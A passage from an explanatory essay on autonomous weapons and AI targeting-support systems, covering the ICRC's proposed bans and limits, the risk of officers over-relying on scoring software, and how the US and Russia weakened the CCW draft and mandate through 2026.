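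The case for a ban without exceptions therefore rests on the ethical argument and on doubts that armies would keep to such narrow uses. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post from 3 December, puts the ethical claim first and calls the ban urgent. It asks states to revisit a specific prohibition, which the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) noted was missing from the draft that CCW experts discussed in August. The ethical claim answers the argument about accuracy only for people who accept that how people are killed can matter more than how many die.

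The doubts about narrow uses are persuasive to more people. An army that buys the drone for the trench can use it in the village a month later, and may only need to change its settings.

### AI that only advises

An AI decision-support system analyses data and advises people on military decisions, such as what to attack, with which weapon and when. Suppose software searches drone footage and phone records and lists ten buildings that probably hold ammunition. An officer picks one and orders an air strike. Because a person chose the specific target, neither the bomb nor the software meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, so the limits proposed in 2021 do not apply. The ICRC also expressly excludes such tools from its 2025 paper.

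The same is true if the software lists people. A state could accept the ban on using autonomous weapons against people and still kill people from a computer-generated list, if an officer chose each target. The officer would still have to obey the rules on attacks.

The two kinds of system may differ very little in practice. Many remote-controlled weapons can already identify or select targets, and the ICRC noted in 2021 that a software upgrade or a change of doctrine could let them fire by themselves. Until then, the safeguard is the officer's approval, and its value depends on how carefully the officer considers the decision.

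A system with good test results can mislead that officer. In an invented example, software scans the phone records of 100,000 people in a city, of whom 1,000 are fighters. It flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians.

| Group | People | Flagged as fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 1,000 | 900 |
| Civilians | 99,000 | 990 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,890 |

The software classifies nearly 99 per cent of the population correctly, yet more than half of the people on its list are civilians. An officer who knew only the first figure might think that each person listed was almost certainly a fighter, and so rely too heavily on the software. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) includes over-reliance among the main risks of these systems, along with inherent unreliability and unpredictability.

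Speed makes the problem worse. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,890 names would take 315 hours, while spending twenty seconds on each would take 10.5 hours. In twenty seconds, an officer can do little more than confirm that the name is on the list. The ICRC fears that military AI will increase the pace and scale of warfare, and a commander who bought the software to strike faster has a reason to prefer the shorter check.

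Even with enough time, the officer may have nothing useful to check. If the software gives a score without reasons, nobody can tell whether the score is based on an intercepted order or on a phone that a man shares with his cousin. The training data may also be biased. If most of the known fighters in it were young men from one district, the software may give high scores to other young men who live there. A second officer who sees only the score will not catch the error.

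The ICRC does not propose banning decision-support systems, but it holds that they should support human decisions about the use of force, not impair or replace them. Giacca has made no known statement on these systems, so this view is attributed only to the ICRC. Software may flag a building as matching the pattern of an ammunition store, but an officer must still decide whether it is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. To do that, the officer needs access to the underlying evidence, enough time to examine it and the authority to reject the recommendation.

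The ICRC also sees a possible benefit for civilians, and it talks to technology companies about designing AI that helps armed forces comply with IHL and reduces civilian harm. Such software could, for example, warn an officer that a clinic has opened next to a target or that a water main runs beneath it. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) discusses the potential and risks of these systems and proposes constraints on how armed forces design and use them.

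Two ICRC advisers, Stewart and Hinds (2023), are more cautious in *Algorithms of war*, where they question the claimed benefits for civilian protection and the tempo of operations. The benefit to civilians depends largely on how an army uses the time it saves. If analysts can study a building in an hour instead of a day, they can use the remaining time to look for civilians inside or to send the commander several more buildings to bomb.

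## Have governments accepted the limits?

Governments have not accepted the ICRC's limits as binding rules. Most say they want a treaty on autonomous weapons. But on 21 November 2026, after twelve years of talks, the members of the CCW agreed only to work on "an instrument" by 2028 and did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The draft text that their experts had adopted in September kept weaker versions of two of the ICRC's three recommendations and left out the third, a ban on targeting people.

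### The talks up to 2025

CCW members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The ICRC also held its own meetings, including one in March 2016 that brought together 70 experts, with 20 states represented. Giacca noted the disagreement there over the terms "automated" and "autonomous" weapons. The choice of words matters because a government that reserves "autonomous" for future machines can support strict rules without giving up any weapon it already owns.

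In the interview where he gave the example of South Africa's tank defences, Giacca also argued that African states should take part in the debate. The CCW's procedure gives African members another reason to attend, because each can accept or refuse a text on equal terms with Russia or the United States. There is no known record of Giacca speaking at the CCW meeting of April 2016 or at later UN meetings.

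At the end of 2016, CCW members set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which consists of government delegations and is open to any member. Its work led to the 11 guiding principles of 2019, which Puscas mentions in *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2026) among the things states have agreed on. The principles affirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Giacca had started from much the same position in 2016. But the principles are not binding and do not limit what a weapon may target or how long it may search.

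In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric used their *Joint call by the UN Secretary General* to ask world leaders to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026. That December, in resolution 78/241, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block a resolution, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. In another resolution in 2025, the Assembly called on CCW members to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty.

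The CCW members had chosen a slower course than the appeal urged. In November 2023, they told the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Delegations could therefore work on the content without deciding whether it would become a treaty, a political declaration or something else. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, put forward a draft and revised it over three years. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), opens with the condition that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. This made provisional agreement easier, but it also let any delegation reopen any line at the end.

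### One objection is enough

The CCW has 128 members and adopts a decision only if none of them objects. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that by September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on binding rules. Of these, 70 were CCW members, about 55 per cent of the membership, which would be enough to win a simple majority vote but not a two-thirds one.

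The rule also covers procedure, so a state can hold up a meeting before discussion of weapons begins. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless the other states restricted observers' participation. The delegations met informally instead, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

The case for consensus is that it keeps the countries that make the weapons in the negotiations, and any rule they adopt has their consent. The CCW adopted its ban on blinding lasers and its stricter rules on mines this way in the mid-1990s. But it has not passed any new law regulating weapons in the 30 years since, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*. A state can also threaten to refuse a text, get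 the others to weaken it, and then join the consensus. This can serve the state better than objecting, and it happened twice in 2026.

### What the ICRC asked for in 2026

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" by having machines target humans, Al-Monitor reported. In 2023 they had wanted a finished treaty by 2026, but now they asked states to decide at the CCW's Review Conference in November to start negotiating one.

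In a working paper sent to the GGE the same month, the ICRC called a July draft report a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. It urged states to keep the draft's definition of the weapons, its detailed measures for human control, and its ban on using the weapons where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. It also wanted to keep the duty to test weapons in realistic and variable environments, which would help with the problem of a weapon tested on the open sea and then used near a port.

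The ICRC then proposed two additions. The first would ban developing or using autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile represents people. The phrase comes from the treaties on anti-personnel mines. The second would allow the remaining weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day. It may be a lawful target while they use it, but by the time the weapon strikes, it may be carrying civilians again. Earlier versions of the chair's draft, including the one from December 2025, had contained this restriction, but the July version did not.

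Some of the ICRC's reasons for the ban on targeting people concern risks away from the battlefield. Police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire them too. These reasons would still apply if the weapons worked perfectly in war, so they support a complete ban better than the risk of battlefield errors does.

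In a separate paper for governments, the ICRC (2026) also appealed to their interests, arguing that clear rules would reduce legal risks and spare developers costly redesigns.

Endorsing a draft without the ban on targeting people was risky. If negotiations began, the ICRC could try to restore the ban, but any addition would need the consent of all 128 members. Any single member could also withhold its agreement unless a provision was deleted.

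### What the experts cut in September

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, in a session that ran past midnight. Hours earlier, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that a majority supported the draft but the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Diplomats said the United States had formally approached at least six countries about the text.

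The *Washington Post* later reconstructed the last day from documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relayed its account for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The final editing took place with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The two countries' diplomats had the group delete requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably, that states consider ethics, and that humans review AI-identified targets before a strike.

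Human Rights Watch gives a similar list. It adds that the group removed references to explainability, traceability, design and development, and that it narrowed the scope from all international law to IHL. The narrower scope weakens the ICRC's argument about policing, which relies on human rights law.

Set against what the ICRC had recommended in 2021, the draft now stands as follows:

| ICRC recommendation | Treatment in the draft | Result |
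|---|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable weapons | The September report restricts weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but no longer mentions predictability or reliability | Weakened |
| Ban weapons that target people | The July draft had no such ban, and the ICRC asked states in August to add one | Absent |
| Regulate the rest: limits on targets | The restriction to objects that are military by nature had gone by July | Absent |
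| Regulate the rest: human control | The September report affirms that human control and judgement are necessary, but not that people must review AI-identified targets before a strike | Weakened |

The first row matters most for Giacca's argument, because he held that reviewers cannot approve a weapon unless they can foresee its effects. A state could still reach that conclusion from the September text, since a weapon with unforeseeable effects will often be impossible to use lawfully. But the text no longer directs states to consider predictability. States already disagree about what the law requires, and this change leaves them less agreed language to hold one another to.

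The report's definition also changed, and now describes a combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this is looser than earlier drafts, which required the parts to be functionally integrated. In a military network, one sensor may spot a possible target, another system may confirm it and a distant launcher may fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances. Read literally, the new wording could make each of them part of an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to include them in legal reviews. Software that only advises an officer today could fall within the definition if the network it feeds can also fire by itself.

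In another respect, the new definition is narrower than the ICRC's, which does not require a weapon to kill people. The new one arguably excludes a weapon that destroys only unmanned radars.

Even so, Sari called the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough because all the members had agreed on a set of elements for the first time. Human Rights Watch thought the report still gave states enough to start negotiating.

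### Who wants a treaty, and who does not?

The number of supporters varies depending on what is counted. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, and a year later there were more than 70 (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument of some kind and about a dozen that oppose one (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

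These figures don't measure support for the ICRC's two bans, because a government can want a treaty and still hope to keep weapons that target soldiers. The July draft had majority support but did not ban targeting people, which suggests that such a ban is less popular than the treaty. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for both bans, but he does not represent any government.

Some large arms producers support negotiations. *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. The group included France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, but not Britain.

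The United States, Russia and Israel were on the other side. The United States preferred something closer to guidelines, saying that IHL already governs how wars are fought. Le Poidevin reported that Russia, India and Turkey supported this position, and that a senior diplomat thought the US position had hardened over the previous six months.

This reason does not easily explain the cuts in September. If existing law already requires a commander to foresee a weapon's effects, as Giacca argued, mentioning predictability in a non-binding report adds no burden. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contained provisions similar to some of those the diplomats deleted, according to the *Washington Post* account that Tan relayed. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of that directive within 90 days, and the government had not published the new version by late September. American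 diplomats may have wanted to avoid making international commitments on provisions the Pentagon was about to change.

Opponents can reply that IHL requires attacks to be lawful but doesn't prescribe technical properties for weapons, so a UN text that did so could gradually become a new standard. But if that is the real objection, the two sides disagree about what existing law requires, and the claim that existing law is sufficient cannot settle the matter.

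### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with two proposed timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold. A protocol is the form the CCW uses for binding rules on a particular kind of weapon. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that morning that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose binding rules.

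Russia began by blocking the agenda. On the third day, the ICRC warned in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. A clear majority had backed Schialer's proposal earlier in the week, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, the sign that delegations had not agreed on them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the last two days:

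| When | What the proposal would have states do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work towards an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
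| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and its account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. News agencies describe the same result. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel.

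Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the decision only put the problem off for two more years.

Earlier mandates offer some support for both views. The United Nations (2022) records that CCW members told the GGE in 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", so the new mandate's verb, "elaborate", is five years old. But the group worked on "possible measures" in 2021 and on "elements of an instrument" from 2023, and it must now produce the instrument itself. That is modest progress for five years. Russia and the United States can still block any provision they dislike and then refuse to make the result binding.

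Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines that way, in a separate process where no single country had a veto. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined that treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably start without them too.
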